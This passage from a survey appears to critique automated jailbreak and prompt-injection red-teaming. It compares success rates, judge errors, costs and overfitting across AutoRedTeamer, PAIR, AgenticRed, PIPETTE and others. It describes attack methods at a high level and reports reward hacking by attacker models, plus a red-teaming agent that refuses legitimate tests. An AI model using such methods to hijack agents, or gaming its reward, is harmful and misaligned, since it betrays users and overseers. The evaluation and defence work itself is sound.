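Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report the opposite tendency in their language-model judges, which too often marked safe answers as unsafe. In the full benchmark, 11.1% of answers counted as unsafe without jailbreaks and 18.7% with them, so both rates may be too high. Their main measure is the difference between the two rates, 7.6 percentage points, which cancels some of the judges' errors if those errors are similar with and without jailbreaks.

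#### Verdicts that change on a second reading

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, and PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0. For one multi-turn attack, the ten-verdict rate was 32% at a temperature of 1 and 86% at 0.

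The test used only ten goals, so each accounted for ten percentage points of a single run's success rate, and the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The ten-verdict rule is also strict. A judge that flags an answer 90% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time (0.9^10), even though the answer may well be harmful. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is simpler, but it makes the verdict repeatable, not necessarily correct. Papers rarely report the judge's temperature, and these results are a reason to report it.

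### AgenticRed under two judges

AgenticRed's results show how much the scores for one set of attacks can differ between two judges. Yuan and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to guide the search, then scored the finished systems with both that classifier and StrongREJECT.

| Target | HarmBench attack success rate | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96% | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 0.59 |
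| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 0.85 |

It would be wrong to conclude that the success rate against Llama 2 fell from 96% to 58%. HarmBench's classifier decides whether the target went along with the request, and the result is a share of goals. StrongREJECT measures how useful the answer would be. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer gets a score based on how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

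score = (specificity + convincingness) / 2

A mean StrongREJECT score of 0.58 could come from 58 perfect answers and 42 refusals, or from 100 mediocre answers. Since the HarmBench rate was 96%, the target probably complied nearly every time but often gave vague or weak answers. The three targets look almost equally vulnerable on HarmBench, but the StrongREJECT scores show that the attacks got much better answers from Qwen3 8B. This may be because Qwen3 8B is more capable, rather than less safe.

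The StrongREJECT scores also help to rule out the worse possibility that AgenticRed's programs learned to produce harmless answers that the HarmBench classifier wrongly counts as successes. The programs may have learned this because they could call the classifier during an attack and stop as soon as it reported a success. Such answers should score badly on StrongREJECT, which was not used in the search.

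Yuan and colleagues also asked five people to label 200 answers and treated the majority vote as the correct label. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier: success | 138 | 13 | 151 |
| HarmBench classifier: failure | 10 | 39 | 49 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The classifier found 93% of the real successes, and people agreed with 91% of the successes it flagged. It wrongly counted 13 of the 52 real failures as successes, a false positive rate of 25%, but it also missed 10 real successes, so its total of 151 is close to the human total of 148. If it was as reliable on Llama 2 as in this sample, the 96% success rate would be about 89% by human judgement (0.96 × 138/151 + 0.04 × 10/49). This supports Yuan and colleagues' view that most of the successes are real, but it doesn't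 support a rate as high as 96%.

Even this check doesn't carry over to other studies that use the same classifier, because the classifier's error rates depend on the answers it judges. It missed 10 of 148 successes here, but nearly half of those in Wan and colleagues' sample.

### What a report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, compare like with like, check that their goals are harmful, and report judge errors separately for each target and attack. To let a reader apply both of their conditions, a report needs to give the following:

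- the claim that the rate is meant to support, and the definition of success behind it, including how partial answers count
- the exact version of the target, with its system prompt, temperature, answer length and any filters around it
- the source and number of the goals, why answering them would be harmful, and how often the target answers them with no attack applied
- the number of attempts per goal, what counts as one attempt, and when the attacker stops
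- the one-shot rate as well as the best-of-K rate, ideally with the whole curve between them
- whether one attack had to work on every goal or each goal got its own
- whether the researchers developed the attack on the same goals or the same target
- the success rate of plain repetition with the same number of attempts
- the judge's model, version, instructions, temperature and cut-off score, and whether the attacker could use the same judge during its search
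- the judge's TPR and FPR against human labels for each target and attack, and how the researchers chose the answers to label
- the margin of error and the number of separate runs
- a log of every attempt, answer and verdict, open at least to auditors, so that others can recompute the rate under a different rule

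## What the published comparisons show about success and cost

Most papers that introduce a red-teaming system include a table in which the new system outperforms competing ones. Its developers usually run the competing systems themselves, so they decide how many attempts each one gets and which costs to count. The AutoRedTeamer paper includes such a table, with enough detail for readers to redo the arithmetic.

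### AutoRedTeamer and its rivals on older models

Zhou and colleagues ran five systems on 240 HarmBench goals against four models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the systems would work against current models. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of model calls per goal, except in the last column, which gives the number of calls each system made before it attacked its first goal.

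| System | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Set-up calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% (26) | 53% (27) | 81% (25) | 4% (25) | none |
| TAP | 60% (762) | 66% (683) | 88% (632) | 5% (723) | none |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% (4) | 16% (4) | 71% (4) | 0% (4) | 6,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% (8) | 76% (6) | 96% (3) | 2% (258) | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% (14) | 69% (16) | 96% (9) | 28% (12) | 82 |

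AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate is seven points higher than AutoRedTeamer's on GPT-4o and equal to it on Mixtral. On both models, AutoDAN-Turbo also needs fewer calls per goal once its set-up is complete. These results contradict the original caption's claim that AutoRedTeamer has a higher success rate at a lower cost on all four models.

Some of these gaps could be luck. If two systems have success rates a₁ and a₂, each measured on n goals, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

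1.96 × √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n + a₂(1 − a₂)/n)

For AutoRedTeamer and AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama 3.1 70B, this gives a margin of 7.7 points, so the 15-point lead is well outside it. On GPT-4o the margin is 8.0 points, so AutoDAN-Turbo's seven-point lead could be due to chance.

The formula treats the two sets of results as separate samples, but both systems attacked the same goals, so a paired test would be more sensitive. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on about 17 more goals than AutoRedTeamer. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for that gap if the two systems had different outcomes on only 70 goals, but still a reasonable one if they differed on 100. A paired test would need both systems' results on each goal, which the paper doesn't give.

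AutoRedTeamer's clearest advantage is on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant target. Zhou and colleagues call AutoRedTeamer the only method with a nontrivial success rate on that model, but the expert-written prompt in its library succeeded on 14% of goals by itself. The full system doubled that rate.

PAIR probably had too small a budget. It averaged 25 calls both on Mixtral, where it succeeded on 81% of goals, and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it succeeded on 4%. If it had stopped at its first success, it should have used far fewer calls on Mixtral. This suggests a limit of about 26 calls per goal, which PAIR used up even when it had already succeeded. Chao and colleagues had allowed up to 90 prompts to the target alone. A larger budget might have raised PAIR's success rate, and stopping at the first success would have lowered its cost.

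#### The same attack on a defended model

Zhou and colleagues also tested the systems on Llama 3.1 70B with three defences. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers. ICD shows the model examples of refusals, and RPO adds a safety prompt found by optimisation.

| Defence | AutoRedTeamer | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 60% |
| SmoothLLM | 74% | 48% |
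| ICD | 54% | 36% |
| RPO | 39% | 7% |

AutoRedTeamer kept almost half of its original success rate against the RPO defence, while PAIR kept about an eighth. Zhou and colleagues plausibly credit AutoRedTeamer's combinations of attacks, since a defence that stops one kind of attack may not stop another. All three defences still helped, and RPO cut AutoRedTeamer's success rate by 43 percentage points.

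### Where "20% higher" and "46% cheaper" come from

Zhou and colleagues claim in the paper's abstract a 20% higher success rate on Llama 3.1 70B and a 46% lower computational cost than "existing approaches". They repeat both figures in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, but don't name the approaches in either abstract.

The 46% matches a comparison with PAIR on Llama 3.1 70B, where AutoRedTeamer used 14 calls per goal and PAIR used 26:

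(26 − 14)/26 = 46%

The same calculation gives savings of 41% on GPT-4o, 52% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% on Mixtral. It leaves out AutoRedTeamer's 82 set-up calls. Including them reduces the saving on Llama 3.1 70B to 45% over 240 goals and 15% over ten, and PAIR uses fewer calls in total for six or fewer goals.

The 20% figure is harder to trace because AutoRedTeamer's lead depends on which method it is compared with and on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or relative to that method's attack success rate.

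| Rival on Llama 3.1 70B | Rival's success rate | Lead in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR or TAP | 60% | 22 | 37% |
| The expert-written prompt | 63% | 19 | 30% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 15 | 22% |

None of these is exactly 20. The paper's appendix reports a 20-point gap between the best fixed pair of attacks, at 83%, and the expert-written prompt, at 63%. If that is the source, the abstract credits the whole system with a result from two published attacks used together. The figure could also be the 22-point lead over PAIR, rounded.

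Both claims are roughly right only for the comparison with PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo had the highest success rate of the four rival systems on this target. AutoRedTeamer's success rate was 15 percentage points higher than AutoDAN-Turbo's, but it used 75% more calls per goal after set-up.

### How the number of goals changes the cost

AutoDAN-Turbo spends most of its calls building a strategy library in advance. For n goals on Llama 3.1 70B, the total number of calls is

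AutoDAN-Turbo: 60,000 + 8n

AutoRedTeamer: 82 + 14n

Over 240 goals, AutoDAN-Turbo makes 258 calls per goal, including set-up, and AutoRedTeamer makes 14. AutoDAN-Turbo needs 59,918 more calls for set-up but six fewer for each goal, so it uses fewer calls in total only after almost 10,000 goals, compared with the 510 in all of HarmBench.

Dividing the total cost by the number of successful goals gives a fairer measure, because a cheap attack that rarely works can be expensive per success.

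| System | Calls for 240 goals | Calls per goal | Calls per successful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 3,442 | 14 | 17 |
| PAIR | 6,240 | 26 | 43 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 6,960 | 29 | 161 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61,920 | 258 | 385 |
| TAP | 182,880 | 762 | 1,270 |

By this measure, AutoRedTeamer has a very large advantage over AutoDAN-Turbo. Zhou and colleagues list 60,000 set-up calls for every target but don't state whether AutoDAN-Turbo built one library or four. If all four targets shared a single library, AutoDAN-Turbo would need about 63 calls per goal, still more than four times AutoRedTeamer's total. TAP needs no set-up calls, but it uses so many per goal that AutoDAN-Turbo's total is lower after 80 goals.

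In the main table, AutoDAN-Turbo uses 258 calls per goal on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This equals 60,000 set-up calls spread over 240 goals, plus 8 calls per goal, so Zhou and colleagues may have counted the set-up twice in this figure. The match may also be a coincidence, because a search that keeps failing makes many calls too.

#### Tokens and running time

The number of model calls is only a rough guide to cost, since providers charge by the token and a call that writes a program can be much longer than one that scores an answer. On GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer averaged 19,000 tokens per goal, or about 1,200 per call. The paper compares AutoRedTeamer's token use with that of other systems only in a graph, so readers can't calculate the exact saving.

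PAIR was the fastest of the three systems on Llama 3.1 70B, finishing in 1 hour 36 minutes, compared with 4 hours 25 minutes for AutoRedTeamer and 6 hours 14 minutes for TAP. AutoRedTeamer made about half as many calls as PAIR but took 2.8 times as long. PAIR took 40 seconds per successful goal and AutoRedTeamer took 81.

PAIR is probably faster because it runs separate conversations in parallel, while AutoRedTeamer has to see the result of one attack before it chooses the next. TAP must also run many calls at once to make 762 of them in about 94 seconds per goal. A developer who tests a model overnight may not mind AutoRedTeamer's three extra hours, but someone waiting for results before a release might prefer PAIR despite its lower success rate.

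### Results on newer models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison with *OpenRT*, a framework that runs 37 published attacks through the same software. DeepSeek V3.2 was used for every supporting role, such as attacker or planner, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. Only a 5 (full compliance) counted as a success. The goals were HarmBench's plain requests.

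OpenRT includes AutoRedTeamer's competitors but not AutoRedTeamer itself. The table also includes AgenticRed, which Yuan and colleagues tested separately. TreeAttack is a tree search like TAP, and EvoSynth evolves a separate attack program for each request.

| System | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 3.5% | 0.5% | 12.0% | 73.5% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 15.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
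| TreeAttack | 23.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 49.5% |
| PAIR | 72.5% | 38.5% | 13.0% | 74.5% |
| X-Teaming | 95.5% | 75.5% | 47.5% | 86.5% |
| EvoSynth | 100% | 99.0% | 74.0% | 100% |
| AgenticRed | 100% | 88% | 48% | not tested |

These targets date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models. Still, the results show that simple attacks had become much less effective by then, while the best automated systems had not. The average attack success rate was lowest against Claude Haiku 4.5, at 13.4%, but EvoSynth succeeded against it on 74% of goals, so the average is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

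OpenRT is less neutral than its uniform set-up suggests, because seven of its ten authors also wrote the paper on EvoSynth, the method that won. They knew how to configure EvoSynth well and may have configured the other methods less well. That is unlikely to explain all of EvoSynth's large lead, but an independent team should repeat the test.

#### AgenticRed's comparison with copied baselines

Yuan and colleagues didn't run the rival systems in their table of commercial models themselves. They say they took the baseline figures from OpenRT, and the figures for the newer models match. But they left out EvoSynth, which did better than AgenticRed on both GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. AgenticRed sends single prompts, and they describe EvoSynth elsewhere as a multi-turn attack, but this difference can't explain the omission because their table includes X-Teaming, which is also multi-turn.

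Copying the figures also meant comparing results scored in different ways. OpenRT counted only full compliance as a success, while Yuan and colleagues appear to have used the HarmBench classifier, which also accepts a clear attempt to comply. AgenticRed therefore probably had an easier standard to meet than the systems it beat.

The number of goals seems to differ too. AgenticRed's rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 goals, while OpenRT's are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200. Even with 50 successes out of 50, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, so AgenticRed's 100% on GPT-5.1 is hard to distinguish from X-Teaming's 95.5%. The two are effectively level on Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPT-5.2, AgenticRed leads by 12.5 points, just more than the margin of error of about 11, which doesn't account for the different judges.

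AgenticRed's high success rates were also expensive to achieve. Yuan and colleagues tested two finished programs, one evolved against Llama 2 7B and the other against Qwen3 8B. Their main table uses the first program's results.

| Target | Llama 2 program: success rate | Queries per success | Qwen3 program: success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 46 | 96% | 20 |
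| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 94 | 70% | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 221 | 44% | 85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 736 | 44% | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 957 | 54% | 55 |

The extra queries doubled the success rate on GPT-5.2. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they raised it by six points, or three goals out of 50, and each success took 17 times as many queries. A developer would do better to run the Qwen3 program first and use the other program only on the goals that remain.

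The initial search for a program costs about $500 to $1,000 for ten generations. Nearly all of that pays for renting three graphics processors for five days, and the calls to GPT-5 cost about $10. Spread over 240 goals, the search adds two to four dollars per goal. The program can then attack other models without a new search, as it did here, so the search cost per goal falls with each further test.

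### One method with several scores

PAIR's success rate on GPT-4o is 53% in the AutoRedTeamer paper and 39% in the AgenticRed paper. If the 39% figure also comes from 200 goals, the margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so chance in the selection of goals is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap alone. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 2% in the AutoRedTeamer paper and 12% in the AgenticRed paper.

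The origin of the 39% is unclear. Yuan and colleagues credit their baselines to OpenRT, but GPT-4o isn't among OpenRT's targets. Their GPT-4o figures for X-Teaming and ActorAttack, 94.3% and 84.5%, match those in the X-Teaming paper, so PAIR's 39% may have come from there too. Without knowing which experiment produced the 39%, nobody can tell whether the attacker, the number of attempts, the goals or the judge explains the difference.

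The ranking of two methods can also change between studies. TAP equalled or beat PAIR on all four targets that Zhou and colleagues tested. In OpenRT's tests on ten models that accept images, PAIR beat TreeAttack on eight. On GPT-5.1 it led by 49 points, far more than sampling error could produce.

Very low scores deserve particular caution. In OpenRT, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 83.5% of goals against Mistral Large 3 but on none against Llama 4 Scout, where PAIR succeeded on 89.5%. OpenRT's published procedure records an attack as a failure if the software crashes while running it. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so a zero could mean that the model resisted every attack or that the program never worked properly with that model.

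Success rates from different benchmarks are even less comparable. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, 2025) reports rates of 91% on Llama 3.1 70B and 94% on GPT-4o, compared with AutoRedTeamer's 82% and 69%. This doesn't show that GOAT is the better system, because its test goals come from a different benchmark, JailbreakBench, and its rates count a goal as a success if any of ten attempts works.

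### How much the attacker model matters

Comparisons between red-teaming systems also depend on the models each system uses. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker for PAIR and TAP, while Mixtral 8x22B ran most of AutoRedTeamer's modules. It is hard to say whether this favored AutoRedTeamer or the other two systems, because GPT-4o was the more capable model but its safety training may have made it more likely to refuse to write attacks.

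Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, varied the attacker and kept the rest of the test fixed. They studied unfaithful answers rather than jailbreaks. The target reads a passage and answers a question about it. The attack succeeds if the answer contradicts the passage or adds something the passage doesn't support. Attackers wrote three kinds of question for each of 500 passages. The most effective kind contained a false premise, such as a wrong claim about where the Normans came from.

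The attackers got no feedback, so they could not revise their questions. Three models judged each answer by majority vote. Each rate below is based on 1,500 questions.

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B as target | Llama 3.1 70B as target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.47% | 1.67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.53% | 2.20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.20% | 2.93% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.93% | 4.33% |
| Command R | 5.60% | 5.40% |
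| Phi-3.5 MoE | 7.47% | 6.67% |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.67% | 7.33% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10.27% | 13.00% |

On the 70B target, the best attacker's success rate was almost eight times the worst attacker's. With 1,500 questions per attacker, chance can't explain a gap that large. Success also varied more by attacker than by kind of question, where average rates ranged only from 3.35% to 7.90%.

Larger models were not reliably better attackers. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did better than the smaller models in their families, but Phi-3.5 mini beat every other model in the test, including the larger Phi-3.5 MoE. Phi-3.5 mini may have done better because it wrote more questions that were confused or that the passage couldn't answer. Such questions could lead to unsupported answers without exposing a weakness that matters in practice. Alotaibi and colleagues don't report question quality for each attacker,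 and their judges often disagreed with GPT-4o about which answers were unfaithful.

The eightfold difference may not carry over to jailbreaking, where an attacker model can revise its attempts and may refuse the task. But the experiment shows that a researcher can't credit a higher success rate to a system's design when the systems being compared used different attackers. Zhou and colleagues could have separated the effect of the design from that of the attacker by also running PAIR and TAP with Mixtral 8x22B. OpenRT avoids this problem by using the same attacker for every method, but this creates a smaller problem because some methods may depend on a model with particular strengths.

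### Labour: 674 attacks in three hours

None of these costs includes the time people spend choosing attacks, configuring software and reading results. Dreadnode, a security company, sells a product that it says reduces this work from weeks to hours. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers of Dreadnode (2026), describes an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, selects and runs attacks, and writes up the findings.

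In the case study, one operator used the agent to test Llama 4 Scout on 68 goals without writing any code. The agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, using three attack methods and five ways of presenting the request, one of which left it unchanged. The company reports a success rate of 85%.

The 85% success rate is too high by the paper's own classification of the outcomes. Of the 674 attacks, 401 were full jailbreaks, 20 were partial and 253 were refusals. The 85% matches the paper's count of 573 "findings", but only 421 attacks got even partial compliance, so the other 152 findings must be refusals. Exactly 152 findings were also rated low severity, so the system probably rated some refusals low severity and still counted them. The success rate for full jailbreaks alone is 59.5%.

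The rates for the three methods don't fit the 85% total either. Dheekonda and colleagues report 100% for Crescendo and Graph of Attacks with Pruning, and 96% for TAP. No average of these rates can be as low as 85%, so they must count something different, perhaps the share of goals on which any version of the attack worked. In OpenRT, Crescendo succeeded on only 30.5% of goals against the same target. Different goals, attackers and judges could explain some of that gap, but the counting method probably explains a good part of it. Dheekonda and colleagues also used one model, Kimi K2, as both attacker and judge.

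The claim that weeks became hours has no measured baseline, because no experts did the same test by hand. The three hours also covered only a small part of the product's library of more than 45 attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment takes days, based on the company's own work. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda adds that skilled people are still better at finding new chains of exploits and at attacks that depend on social context. The agent sometimes refuses to assemble a legitimate test because its underlying model treats the request as harmful, and then a person has to step in or choose another model.

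The speed of the attacks is still believable, and useful to a small team that would otherwise have to write the software. But a person has to check what the agent finds, particularly when the judge counts refusals as findings. The case study produced 232 findings rated critical. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 19 hours, over six times as long as the attacks. Help Net Security similarly says that the skilled work moves from building tests to deciding which findings reflect a real risk. Dheekonda and colleagues don't report how long the operator spent on review, so the three hours measure computing time rather than labour.

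## Overfitting and repeated attacks

Reviewers of hundreds of successful attacks must check how many are distinct and whether they would work elsewhere. An attacker overfits when it learns the peculiarities of the test it practises on instead of weaknesses that matter elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues warn that optimising one kind of attack in isolation covers too few of the possible attacks, and they designed AutoRedTeamer to combine attacks. But AutoRedTeamer keeps the test cases that beat its current target and replaces those that fail, so its findings can still be narrow and specific to that model.

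An attacker can overfit in four ways, and each needs a different test.

| Overfitting to | What the attacker has learned | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A target | The quirks of one model | Run the attacker unchanged on other developers' models, next to an untrained attacker |
| A judge | How to get a verdict of "success" | Rescore the same answers with people, or with a judge the attacker never used |
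| A benchmark's goals | How to pursue the goals it practised on | Score it on kinds of goal it has never seen, using the same judge |
| One technique | A single way of building an attack | Label the successes by technique, train a defender on them, then attack it with other techniques |

### New targets and new judges

A lower success rate on a new model doesn't prove overfitting, because the new model may be harder to attack. On two targets, Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI, which needs no training, with two attackers that do. PIMiner, the system in *Agent Against Agent* (2026), builds a library of strategies by practising, and had practised on one of the targets, Qwen3.6-35B. CtH ("Climbing the Hill") is a model trained by reinforcement learning against a series of increasingly robust targets.

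| Attacker | Practised on | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed injection | nothing | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AutoPI, full search | nothing | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| PIMiner | Qwen3.6-35B | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| CtH | other models | 84.1% | 5.2% |

Most of CtH's drop from 84.1% to 5.2% probably comes from Haiku 5.5's resistance rather than overfitting. AutoPI wasn't trained, so it couldn't overfit, yet its success rate still fell by 86%, compared with 94% for CtH. The four attackers succeeded on four, six, five and five of the 97 Haiku scenarios, which is too few to rank them.

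Overfitting to a judge is easier to isolate because researchers can score the same answers twice, as Yuan and colleagues did with AgenticRed. A team at NVIDIA ran into this problem in early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, when they rewarded an attacker whenever a single garak detector flagged the target's reply. Garak is an open-source vulnerability scanner whose detectors use text patterns and other simple programs. The attacker tended to produce simpler attacks and more often earned its reward without achieving the real goal, which researchers call reward hacking. The team then switched to a language-model judge with a separate scoring guide for each goal and found no significant reward hacking.

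### Familiar and unfamiliar goals

AutoRedTeamer's evaluation doesn't rule out overfitting to HarmBench's goals. The system's strategy proposer tests each new attack on a subset of HarmBench, and Zhou and colleagues then scored the finished system on 240 HarmBench goals. They don't say in their description of the validation step that the two sets were separate, so some attacks may have been scored on goals that helped shape them. Using HarmBench's 100 development goals for validation would have avoided this doubt.

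Any overlap probably had a small effect, because only the new attacks went through this validation, and they added seven percentage points to the success rate against Llama 3.1 70B.

PIMiner provides a cleaner check for overfitting. Its developers built its library using 20 of the 41 scenarios in IPI Arena, the public release from the prompt-injection contest that OpenAI also used. When Damianakis and Psounis tested it on all 41, it succeeded on 9 of the 21 scenarios that hadn't been used to build the library and 7 of the 20 that had. These results show no sign of overfitting, though the number of scenarios is small.

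#### The general-purpose attacker

The NVIDIA team wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language, including kinds of goals it had not been trained on. For each goal, a large model (Qwen3-235B) wrote concrete examples, ways to disguise the request and a scoring guide. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then learned to write attacks from these materials. It received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

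The familiar test used the training goals with new examples and disguises. The unfamiliar goals were new to the attacker, and the team chose them to include harms that ordinary content-safety datasets rarely cover. The main results in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, published in April 2026, are these:

| Goals | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
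| Familiar | 33.9% | 85.0% | 51.1 points |
| Unfamiliar | 20.9% | 29.4% | 8.5 points |

Training helped on both kinds of goal, but the gain was about six times as large on the familiar ones. However, Qwen3-235B scored the familiar goals using the guides it had written, while garak's detectors scored the unfamiliar ones. A detector that misses many successes lowers both the measured success rate and the measured gain from training, so some of the difference between the rows may come from the detectors. On some unfamiliar goals, both attackers scored zero because the preparation step had changed the goal into something the detector did not check for.

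The effect of training length is better evidence of overfitting. Success on familiar goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but on some unfamiliar goals it peaked earlier. The team suspects that the attacker began to overfit after the first pass. The judge and the goals stayed the same, so neither can explain the decline.

How the team chose its best attacker also mattered. They picked the version in the table for its performance on familiar goals, but another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar ones. A developer who wants an attacker for new risks should therefore set aside some unfamiliar goals for choosing between versions and others for the final score.

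On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models. When training included a reward for diversity, some attackers produced more varied attacks and succeeded more often on unfamiliar goals. But the reward also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### PIPETTE: a larger collection and a weaker defender

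Developers also use successful attacks to train more robust models, and repetitive attacks can harm this training even when their success rate is high. A study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested this with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published attackers that train a language model to write prompt injections.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that its attacker, RL-Hammer, succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5 with an added defence. An attacker trained only against a robust target rarely succeeds, so it gets little reward to learn from. RL-Hammer therefore also trains against easier targets. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attacker that trains against a single hard target and handles the scarce reward by adjusting how random its choices are and how strongly each result affects its training.

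In the study described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026), researchers ran both attackers against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successes, then attacked both copies with three methods that neither copy had seen. The last row of the table gives each copy's worst result.

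| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 385 of 560 (68.75%) | 187 of 560 (33.39%) |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hard cases in which the retrained model was hijacked | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks, but the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack. The difference is only eight of 40 cases, or 20 points. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error would be slightly larger, at about 21 points. The researchers also chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had succeeded in them against the unprotected model, so the rates apply to known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

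The same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. This adds only a little support, because even if the collections did not really differ, at least three of four comparisons would favor RL-Hammer about 31% of the time. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that the larger collection made a worse defender. It is better evidence that a collection with twice the success rate and 67% more attacks need not give any extra protection.

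#### Why more attacks might not help

The researchers attribute the result at least partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick across tasks. The defender then trains on thousands of rewordings of a few attacks and remains vulnerable to others. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer's developers reported that the system satisfied its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

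By the researchers' own measure, both collections gained little variety after the early part of training. This would explain why PISmith's extra attacks added little. It explains less well why they did worse than RL-Hammer's, since those were repetitive too, and the two collections may differ in other ways. To isolate the effect of variety, a researcher would train on sets of attacks that were the same size but covered different numbers of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar jailbreaking study, in which robustness to unseen attacks improved as a training set of fixed size covered more attack skills.

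In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues at the same three institutions had published a related experiment in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They trained Qwen3-4B on fixed injection templates and on RL-Hammer's attacks, which had clustered around two templates. This narrow training lowered the average success rate across all the unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the protection was uneven. Against one unseen family of attacks, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Those percentages are consistent with a rise from 36 to 43 cases out of 140, which could be chance.

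Large developers have seen such gaps too. Damianakis and Psounis point to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes training the model to recognise injections in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted.

#### The remedy

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, groups successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker a bonus for each success that uses a new technique. PIPETTE also trains the defender to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. The check is meant to prevent a common failure in which a hardened agent sees suspicious text and abandons the user's task instead of just ignoring the attack.

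Standard attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the two small models trained this way. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to four of the 40 hard cases (10%) across three models. With no attack present, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks (64.95%), compared with 60 (61.86%) before, so the training did not make the agent noticeably less useful.

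PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the defender's reasoning, so these results can't show how much the variety of attacks contributed. In the June experiments, He and colleagues tested the two parts separately. Keeping the same kind of attack data and adding only the reasoning check cut the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of an adaptive attacker from 40.0% to 27.5%.

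They tested the diversity reward by training a new defender on the attacks from each of five successive stages, then attacking it with an unseen method. With the reward, the attack success rate fell from 50% at the first stage to 20% at the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends support rewarding diversity, but the run with the reward started with a much higher success rate and ended only five points lower than the other run, so the evidence for more varied attacks is weaker than the evidence for the reasoning check.

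### Attacks that transfer to other models

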